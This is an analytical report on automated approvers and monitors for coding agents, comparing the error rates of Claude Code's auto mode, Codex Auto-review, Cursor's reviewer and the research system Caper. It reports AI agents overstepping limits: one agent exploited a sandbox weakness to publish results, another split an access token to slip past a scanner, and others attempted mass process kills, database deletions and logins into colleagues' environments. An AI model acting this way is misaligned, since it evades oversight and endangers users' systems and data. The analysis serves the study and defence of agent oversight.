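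When most misses are mild but a few are disastrous, a team that estimates the average harm of a miss from its own recent experience will usually estimate it too low. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 harmful actions do as much harm as 50 false positives, and that the remaining one does as much as a million. The average miss is then as harmful as about 10,000 false positives, far above the break-even point of 507, so the strict monitor is the right choice. Yet there is an 86% chance that the lenient monitor's 15 extra misses include no disaster. In that case the team would see harm equal to 750 false positives, compare it with the 7,600 needless blocks avoided, and wrongly conclude that the lenient monitor was the better choice.

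Using the same average can also make a monitor needlessly strict. If the disasters all involve one recognisable kind of command, such as deletions from the customer database, the company can block those commands with a fixed rule or always ask a person about them. Each remaining miss is only as bad as 50 false positives, so the lenient monitor is the right choice for everything else. Anthropic's default rules partly follow this approach. They single out irreversible losses, such as the mass deletion of cloud storage, but let agents edit files inside a project without a check because users can review those edits through version control.

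Making an action reversible is often better than any choice of threshold. A backup taken before each deletion lowers C_M without adding interruptions. It helps only if someone notices the damage while the backup still exists, and it can't retrieve data that an agent has sent to a stranger.

For the largest losses, expected loss may be the wrong guide even when it is estimated correctly. It counts a thousand small losses the same as one loss a thousand times as large, but a company can absorb many retries and cannot recover from bankruptcy. The estimate may also be wrong by a factor of ten if the monitor cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. One alternative is to limit one type of error and then minimise the other. Sadhuka and colleagues limit false alarms, but for catastrophic actions it makes more sense to limit the miss rate and accept the resulting interruptions.

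A monitor can also have more than one threshold. Swets and colleagues point to law schools that admit applicants above one score almost automatically, reject those below another, and read the applications in between more closely. An approver could likewise allow low-risk actions, refuse high-risk ones and ask a person about the rest. Suppose that asking takes one minute of the person's time, a wrong refusal wastes ten minutes, and a miss does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes. Suppose also that the person always answers correctly. Asking is then better than allowing once the chance that the action should be stopped exceeds 0.1%, and better than refusing until that chance reaches 90%. The middle band is this wide because the example assumes a careful person with time to spare, and Sorkin and Woods warned designers against assuming that.

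### OpenAI's argument for precision

OpenAI has made the most explicit case for putting fewer false alarms ahead of fewer misses, in describing its code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment's expected benefit to exceed its expected cost, and they choose findings to maximise:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

This rule adds the burden of verification to the standard rule, because someone has to check the comment whether it is right or wrong. If *S* is the loss a correct comment prevents, *V* is the burden of verification and *F* is the damage done by a false alarm, the reviewer should comment when the probability that the comment is correct is at least (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). When *V* is zero, this reduces to the standard rule.

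If checking a comment takes five minutes, a false alarm wastes ten more, and catching an ordinary bug saves an hour, the reviewer should speak up at 21% confidence or more. For a flaw that would take 100 hours to repair, the threshold is 0.25%. The formula therefore favours precision only for minor findings. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a correct comment about a typo in someone's private notebook may even have negative value.

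Their preference for precision rests more on the claim that people bypass a noisy check. They call their balance "an opinionated guess" and let users change it through project-specific instructions. For the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training its models to write code, they instead put catching mistakes first and accept over-sensitivity, because no developer has to read the false alarms.

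An automated approver is like those training checks in that the agent handles most of the false positives, and *V* is close to zero. A miss is also worse for an approver than for a code reviewer. Tests and human readers may still catch bad code that the reviewer misses, and developers can repair it after release, but a deletion that an approver wrongly allows has already happened. For both reasons, an approver should be stricter than a code reviewer.

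The claim about bypassing does carry over, because users can switch an approver off. The two published settings of auto mode catch 93.4% and 83% of harmful actions. If the stricter setting led people to switch off monitoring for more than about 11% of their work, and the quieter one led nobody to do so, the quieter one would stop more harm overall, even if interruptions do no harm in themselves. That figure is plausible, so anyone who wants a strict approver has to take it seriously. But how many people would switch monitoring off is an empirical question, and an employer can remove the option.

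False alarms are also harder to count than they appear in the formula. In a talk about the code reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing several of its comments as wrong, then discovering after an hour of investigation that they were correct. Trębacz also warned that relying on the available measures could lead a team to focus on what it can measure rather than on the worst cases.

### Telling a model what its errors cost

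The obvious way to apply a cost ratio to a language-model monitor is to write it in the prompt. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. For each of 360 issues from Python code repositories, they took one AI-written patch that had passed a set of tests and one that had failed. Four model reviewers estimated the probability that each patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. Accepting a failing patch corresponds to a miss, and rejecting a passing one to a false positive.

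In the main comparison, each reviewer saw the same 400 patches under two prompts. The first weighted accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one equally, and gave a threshold of 50%. The second weighted accepting a bad patch ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, and gave the matching threshold of 9.1%. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including a card with a warning or an all-clear from a separate monitor model. Since the patch and the evidence were the same, the estimated probability should not have changed, but it moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

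Much of that movement is noise. When Kudum and colleagues repeated some calls with an identical prompt, the answers still differed by 4.6 to 15.4 points. In that smaller comparison of 40 cases per reviewer, changing the costs added 2.0 to 6.8 points to the noise, though the increase for DeepSeek could be zero. The reviewers also did not all move in the same direction. On a related set of cases, three lowered their estimates on average under the 10:1 prompt, and Grok's barely changed.

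The decisions were worse than the size of those shifts might suggest. Kudum and colleagues subtracted 10 points for each bad patch accepted and 1 point for each good patch rejected, so a reviewer that rejected everything would lose 1 point per issue.

| Reviewer | Average change in stated probability (points) | Change beyond ordinary noise (points) | Loss from its own decisions at 10:1 | Loss if code applies the 10:1 rule to its equal-cost estimates |
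|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 | 2.0 | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.3 | 4.9 | 3.74 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than rejecting every patch. GPT-5.5 had the lowest loss when the two errors were weighted equally and the highest at 10:1, where its loss implies that it accepted at least 27% of the failing patches. Three reviewers followed their assigned threshold in 88% to 98% of cases, but their estimates were poor. Mistral sometimes seems to have worked backwards from the threshold. When the card showed an all-clear, it gave the exact threshold as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, and it never gave that number when the prompt did not contain it.

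Kudum and colleagues then separated the steps. The reviewer estimated the risk without seeing how the two kinds of error were weighted, and ordinary code adjusted that estimate, combined it with the monitor's score and applied the threshold. When the errors were weighted equally, this design accepted 58% to 68% of patches and had lower losses than the reviewers' adjusted scores alone. At 10:1 it accepted no patches, so it avoided the single prompt's heavy losses only by matching a rule that rejects everything.

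That result depends on half the patches being bad. When accepting a bad patch is weighted ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, a patch is accepted only if its risk of being bad is below 9.1%. These scores were too weak to bring the risk down that far from 50%. An agent's actions start from a risk of perhaps 0.1%, which is already below the threshold, so with the same weighting and equally weak scores, the separated design would allow nearly all of them. The experiment also changed the weighting and the threshold together, so it is unclear which of the two disturbed the estimates.

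Even so, it gives good reason to keep costs out of a prompt that asks for a probability and to apply them in code. That may not be enough for agents. With a cost ratio of 1,000, the code would have to distinguish a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.2%, but these models' answers moved by several percentage points when nothing had changed. The code would first need to adjust the scores against a large set of labelled actions.

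Plain instructions seem to shift a threshold in the intended direction. Anthropic tells the first check in auto mode to "err on the side of blocking", and it blocks far more than the full system, though the later review also differs by reasoning before it answers. But no such phrase specifies how much worse a missed harmful action is than a needless block. A team that uses one should measure both error rates before and after adding it, estimate the base rate, and work out how many needless blocks it now accepts for each harmful action it stops.

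## What developers of coding agents measure and report

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures for false positives and misses by their automated approvers. Both companies have far better data on false positives than on misses, so the better-measured figure is the one that improves when an approver is more lenient.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic explains that most actions in auto mode never reach the approver. Claude Code allows read-only tools, such as file search, and anything the user's own rules permit. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project. Everything else goes to the approver, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and launching other agents. Auto mode ignores user rules that would allow arbitrary code, such as a rule permitting every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the check.

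The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the tools' output, where an attacker could plant instructions. When Anthropic included both, the approver did worse on a test of overeager actions. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things users had clearly asked for. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex does receive the agent's visible updates and tool outputs, though not its hidden reasoning.

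Auto mode's approver makes the quick check described earlier, then uses the same material to reason about any action that check flags. Because the second step reviews only flagged actions, it cannot catch a harmful action that the quick check missed, though it can let through one that was flagged.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
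| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step clears about 95% of the quick check's false positives, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the synthetic ones that the quick check had rightly flagged. Some of this is a real improvement, not just leniency. Suppose the quick check had an adjustable threshold, and its suspicion scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless actions and one for overeager ones. Raising the threshold until the quick check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions would make it miss about 41% of the overeager ones, compared with 17% for the two steps together.

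Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses its staff examined, the approver had identified the action as dangerous but allowed it on weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. That conclusion depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless block, and Anthropic doesn't say what ratio it used.

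A false positive usually leads to only one retry, but it also counts toward Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks in a session. At the quick check's false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions sent for review, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%. A company that wanted a stricter approver would probably have to raise the limit too, which would give a misbehaving agent more attempts before anyone looks.

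In March 2026, Anthropic presented auto mode as a substitute for running with no checks. It said the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August, and an update in October extended this to most of the company's other Claude apps. The main justification was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

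The approver also now receives information on whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it, and whether a code upload is going to a public or private destination. This information can reduce both errors at once. The approver should also never approve some transfers of private data, even if the user asks. But the August article gives no new false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether auto mode has become stricter or more lenient since March.

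One of the article's examples shows how much damage a single miss might do. During a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 computing environments and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

### From 10,000 actions to three stops

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Codex's Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent takes 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, without review, and asks to cross the sandbox boundary for the other 720. The reviewer approves 713 of these requests and denies 7, the denials described earlier, after which the agent stops to ask the user three times. With manual approval, all 720 requests would halt the agent.

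The reviewer approves 713 of 720 requests, or 99.0%, close to the 99.1% that OpenAI measured on real requests. Adding the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox gives 9,993 out of 10,000, or 99.93%, which OpenAI calls the "effective approval rate". This rate measures how smoothly the agent runs, but it is a poor measure of the reviewer, because even a reviewer that refused every request would score 92.8%.

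The number of stops falls from 720 to 3, a 240-fold reduction, which fits OpenAI's claim that sessions halt for approval roughly 200 times less often. Most of the reduction comes from the reviewer approving requests. The agent's ability to recover from a denial accounts for a factor of only 2.3. If a stricter reviewer denied 14 requests instead of 7, and the agent recovered equally often, there would be 6 stops. The reduction would then be only 120-fold, even if all seven extra denials prevented serious harm.

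OpenAI reports recall on three sets of test cases:

- The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations.
- It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data.
- On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, it denied at least one action in 96.1% of runs.

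The 99.3% recall figure excludes attacks that delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues mention in a footnote that recall is 90.2% when these are included. They say that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may be right, but people who judge a case's seriousness after seeing that the reviewer allowed it are likely to give the reviewer the benefit of the doubt, so it would be better to grade the cases beforehand.

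The 96.1% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because denying any action in a run counts as a success. A reviewer that denied 1% of requests at random would be credited with catching 18% of runs containing 20 requests, even though some of its denials would come after the damage was done.

OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it does not protect against an agent that hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

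All these figures come from April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published its August article. OpenAI also lists Auto-review among the controls on its persistent agents, so its use now extends beyond what the April tests covered.

When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends that users change the sandbox before making the reviewer more permissive. A user might add a scratch folder where the agent may write, or exempt a specific command that runs tests. This reduces reviews without loosening review of the remaining requests. It works only if the exemptions are narrow, and OpenAI warns against exempting every command that starts with "python".

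### Friction on real work, misses on test sets

A third developer, Cursor, also calls its coding agent's approver Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak describe it in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* as a small model that can open files before it decides, because a command such as "python script.py" may be safe or dangerous depending on the script's contents. For a test set, they reduced about 12 hours of their colleagues' sessions to 6,122 labelled examples and added synthetic cases in which an agent reads secrets or touches live data.

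| Approver | Friction | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | Blocks 0.4% of harmless actions in real use | 17% of 52 real cases; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Denies 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions; 0.7% or 9.8% of synthetic prompt injections, depending on the attacks included |
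| Cursor's Auto-review | Blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews; about 7% of chats have an interruption | No figure given |

The rates in this table are not comparable enough to rank the three products. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests to leave the sandbox that were denied, and those denials make up only 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 tool calls include the file reads and edits that skip the approver. If only a fifth of the calls reached the approver, blocking 0.4% of all calls would mean blocking 2% of those it reviewed. The miss rates are also hard to compare, because Anthropic's overeager cases are real and OpenAI's are synthetic.

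Gomes and McPeak removed duplicates of common actions from Cursor's test set, so a command that developers run hundreds of times a day may count no more than one they run once a month. This is sensible when the aim is to cover many situations, but the error rate on such a set is not the rate users would experience. A monitor that wrongly blocks one very common command could do well on the test and still interrupt developers unbearably often.

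Gomes and McPeak also ran cases repeatedly to find those where the approver gave different answers, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four. They took this as a sign that the policy or the prompt was unclear, and tightened it until the answers became more consistent. Consistency is useful, but an approver can also achieve it by always allowing an ambiguous action. Without a miss rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether that happened.

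Friction is easier to measure because ordinary use produces the data. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks an agent or prompts a user, and where the settings need tuning. Its security team also uses the logs to investigate suspicious events, after another model does the first round of sorting.

Some figures on how often oversight interrupts agents don't distinguish justified blocks from mistaken ones. At Gusto, a business software company, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the approver is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. A user at Gusto found its interventions sensible, but the figure would be the same if every block had been a mistake.

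### When approval counts as proof that an action is harmless

Calculating a false-positive rate requires deciding which actions were harmless. The easiest method is to rely on the user's earlier decision to approve or refuse each one. OpenAI measured the 99.1% acceptance rate this way, comparing Auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved in March 2026.

But people approve requests without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues themselves list fatigue among the reasons users approve commands they don't fully understand. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

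Suppose that agents make 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. Users approve all the harmless requests and, out of habit, 43 of the harmful ones (86%, the share of dangerous commands that the paid testers approved in Anthropic's experiment). The set of requests treated as harmless because users approved them then contains 9,993 requests, including the 43 harmful ones. A good reviewer that denies 90% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones would deny about 89 requests in this set, for an acceptance rate of 99.1%. A reviewer that cannot detect harm and denies 0.5% of all requests would score higher, at 99.5%.

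In this example, 39 of the good reviewer's 89 decisions counted as errors are correct, so scoring against the label overstates its false-positive rate. Using the score to improve the product is dangerous because every change that brings the reviewer closer to the users' decisions raises the score, including changes that teach it to approve what tired people approve.

Habitual approval can distort the miss rate as well. Anthropic drew its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harmful actions that the employee approved and nobody noticed later. If people and models tend to overlook the same things, auto mode probably misses more than 17% of all overeager actions, but cases that someone noticed cannot show how much more.

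Developers could fix much of the problem with the false-positive rate with little work. At an acceptance rate of 99.1%, the reviewer rejects only about 90 of every 10,000 requests that users approved. A few careful people with time to look up what each command would have done could read all 90 and separate the correct rejections from the real false positives. To find harm that both the user and the reviewer missed, they would also need to read a random sample of the requests that both approved, which would be slow because harmful actions are so rare.

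Codex lets a user approve one retry of a denied action, and OpenAI tracks how often users do this. Such an override may mean that the reviewer was wrong or that the user was in a hurry.

### How users escape frequent prompts

The case for fewer interruptions is strong, and the best evidence is how users respond when an agent repeatedly asks for permission. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval.

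The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are inattentive. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive person who refuses only harmful actions will approve 99.9% of prompts. The comparison with plans does not show inattention conclusively either, since people may reject a plan because they would prefer to do the work differently. The testers' poor performance on planted commands is much better evidence that people stop reading.

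Users' changes to their settings are harder to explain away. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules that allow interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files or send them anywhere. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

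Codex users behave similarly. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always let the agent start a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

If harmful actions were equally common in all sessions, permission prompts could stop at most 75% of them, even if users read every prompt perfectly, because the other 25% of sessions have no prompts. Auto mode's measured 83% is higher, provided people leave it on. The real advantage may be smaller, since some of the sessions without checks presumably run in disposable environments where an agent can do little damage. Anthropic recommends skipping permission checks only in isolated environments, but its 25% figure doesn't show how many users follow that advice.

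This is a good reason to replace constant prompts with an automated approver, but a weaker reason to make that approver lenient. By the earlier calculation, auto mode's quieter setting would prevent more harm than its stricter one at 11% of work, and the 25% is well above that. But those users were avoiding prompts that stopped the agent each time. A strict approver that sends its refusals back to the agent might drive away far fewer people, though Anthropic has not published a test of this.

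Users who stop approving each of an agent's actions may still oversee it. Anthropic studied Claude Code users who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

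Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who dislike the tool may never reach 750 sessions. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about safety. Users interrupted most often to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the data doesn't separate those from the rest.

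Watching also works better against slow failures than fast ones. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but will rarely be quick enough to stop a command that deletes a folder in a second. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls that customers' agents make through its API are irreversible. A person could therefore watch most of the work and still approve the few actions that can't be undone. Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its evidence supports that argument but doesn't count against requiring approval for irreversible actions.

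### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the harm that occurred under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

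These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would have the worse record overall despite its lower percentage. The order reverses whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely as manual ones to be flagged. That could happen if, for example, auto mode's own blocks help to trigger flags, since the comparison would then include many sessions in which auto mode had prevented the harm. If auto mode sessions are less likely to be flagged, auto mode's true advantage is larger than the reported one.

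Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm and might produce more of it, even if people are better reviewers than auto mode.

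The comparison therefore cannot show that switching a given user from manual approval to auto mode reduces harm. But it makes it harder to believe that manual approval, as people practise it, provides much protection. Anthropic could learn more by assigning the mode at random for routine work and counting serious harm per session, including sessions its systems had not flagged. It could also count harm per hour of work, because auto mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

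The claim that auto mode makes people more productive has similar problems. Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, but people who adopt a new mode early may already have been the heaviest users of agents.

### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

Approvers that judge one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The task's instructions said to publish them on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox to do so. In another case, a scanner blocked the model for using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and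 rejoined them when the program ran, to keep the scanner from recognising it.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the session continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

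Some of those judgements are questionable. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill in its computing environment, but the command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated this as minor because nothing happened, the rating reflects luck, and a similar miss could do real damage. In another case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' environments, and failed.

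OpenAI restored limited access after these tests. It describes the first version of the safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and says it has since tuned them to interrupt less, without weakening them. This was worth trying because each false positive from this monitor halts the work and requires a person to look at it, which uses up the attention that Sorkin and Woods wanted designers to protect. The monitor also has more chances to be wrong during long runs.

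But OpenAI does not give the false-positive or miss rate from before or after the tuning, so outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards are still as strong. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that is reassuring only to the extent that the tuned monitor or someone at the company would have noticed one. Replaying the same incidents with the old and new settings would be a better test. OpenAI would have to run each incident several times, because a model does not always repeat its misbehaviour, and include ordinary sessions to measure how many needless pauses the tuning had removed.

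## Benchmark tests and the problem of counting misses

Outsiders can check a developer's figures by testing its monitor on actions they have already labelled as harmful or harmless. Several research groups published such benchmarks in 2026. Harmful actions are rare in ordinary work, so researchers usually write their own examples, and the miss rate depends heavily on which ones they write.

### A stress test of auto mode

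*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode. The test used 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each request made the user's aim clear but left some doubt about which targets it covered, how many there were or how risky the job was. Ji and colleagues compared each of the agent's 253 actions that changed something with what the user had authorised. They counted an action as harmful if it went further than that, even if it did little damage.

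*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Machine Heart's summary of the study, gives the outcomes for all 253 actions. The error rates in the paper then determine how those outcomes divide between the actions the approver reviewed and those it never saw.

| | All actions | Reviewed | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Harmful, allowed | 115 | 64 | 51 |
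| Harmless, blocked | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Harmless, allowed | 89 | 47 | 42 |
| Miss rate | 81.0% | 70.3% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 19.8% | 31.9% | 0% |

Auto mode exempts file edits inside the project from review, so 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) never reached the approver. Of those, 51 were harmful, which means the miss rate would have been 36% even with a perfect approver. In general, if a share *u* of harmful actions skips review and the approver misses a share *m* of the rest, the overall miss rate is *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*.

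Counting unreviewed actions also lowers the false-positive rate, from 31.9% to 19.8% in this test, because nothing can block them. A developer that reports the rate over all actions can therefore lower it by exempting more actions from review.

Part of the gap comes from the test setup. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, when the job was to clear out old build files. Agents often edited files instead on that job because the command-line tool they expected was missing. They would probably make fewer such edits in a properly equipped project.

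The results for reviewed actions are more worrying. The approver blocked 27 of 91 harmful actions (30%) and 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%), so blocking three in ten at random would have worked about as well.

These results are consistent with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on 52 real overeager actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work tested, since every request in their set was deliberately ambiguous. For example, an approver that misses 5% of clear violations and 70% of ambiguous ones would have a miss rate of about 17% on a test set in which 18% of the harmful cases are ambiguous, and 70% on a set in which all of them are. Anthropic's review of its misses fits this account, because most of them involved weak evidence that the user had agreed.

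A company whose staff write short, loose requests should expect a miss rate between 17% and 81%, because the lower figure does not estimate how auto mode handles vague instructions and the higher one does not estimate how much harm it misses in daily use. Both figures may also be out of date, because Anthropic has changed what the approver sees and made auto mode the default on several plans since Ji and colleagues published in April.

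The error rates also varied with the stakes. According to Machine Heart, auto mode blocked 9.2% of harmless actions in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk ones. Its miss rate fell from 94.4% when a request concerned a single object to 77.6% when it covered the widest range. Auto mode is right to be stricter where a miss would do more harm, but it still missed more than three-quarters of the harmful actions in the group where it did best.

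### Judging a command by its effects

An approver may do badly because it cannot see what matters, such as what a script will do when a command runs it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an approver called Caper that runs each command and then judges what the command did.

Caper works inside a container, a sealed-off environment with no network access. It saves a copy of the container, runs the agent's command and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts. Caper then condenses this record, typically about 60 kilobytes, into a report of about 1 kilobyte. A language model compares the report with the user's request and the conversation so far. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

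To measure both kinds of error, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects. In each one, an ordinary request asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Every dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and project files, but in the twin the tool does only its job, so blocking it is always a false positive. An approver that sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart.

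Wu and colleagues also used 682 tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark in which an agent causes a specific harm if it carries out a legitimate request carelessly. The table compares Caper with six other systems.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Paired dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules, then a model) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
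| TS-Guard (model) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (model with a written policy) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (model with fixed safety categories) | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS (shows the agent its changes afterwards) | 21.2% | 35.3% | never blocks |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Qwen3Guard's perfect score on the twins is meaningless, because it blocked nothing in the dangerous tasks either. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in the same share of the twins, so it could not distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna as the approver's model, which is not how Anthropic supplies it. TS-Guard did worse than having no approver. It blocked 39% of all commands in the paired tasks but stopped the harmful one in only 9% of the dangerous tasks, and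 it may have prevented agents from inspecting the tools before running them.

The best evidence that information made the difference is an experiment in which Wu and colleagues kept Caper's model and changed only the information it received.

| What the approver sees | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
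| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the approver the conversation reduced harm but led it to block more twins, much as a stricter threshold would. Predicting the effects reduced harm further but left false positives unchanged. Only the observed effects nearly eliminated false positives while keeping harm low. In signal detection theory, this corresponds to a higher ROC curve, meaning that the approver was better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones at any threshold.

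A weaker model gained less from observed effects. They cut its false positives from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of tasks ending in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so good evidence helps only if the approver can interpret it.

The paired tasks favour Caper because all the harm in them consists of file changes, which Caper records but which are invisible to most of its rivals. SABER is a fairer comparison, and Caper still let through less than half as much harm as auto mode on it. But SABER has no harmless twins, so it cannot measure how often Caper would interrupt ordinary work. Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of SABER tasks. Agents safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper and 57.4% without any approver. Caper's 1.0% false-positive rate on the harmless twins in the paired tasks reflects one false positive in 102, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

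Caper also cannot undo effects outside the container, such as a message to a customer or a change to a remote database. For commands with only local effects, Caper seems well worth the half-second that the container adds to each allowed command.

### Other tests that count both errors

Clearer rules can help too. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested small, fast models that estimate how likely an action is to match each rule in a list, such as "permanently deletes data". With one-sentence rules, the model Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of violations and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to each rule, the model detected 98.2% of violations and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions. On new scenarios, interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions.

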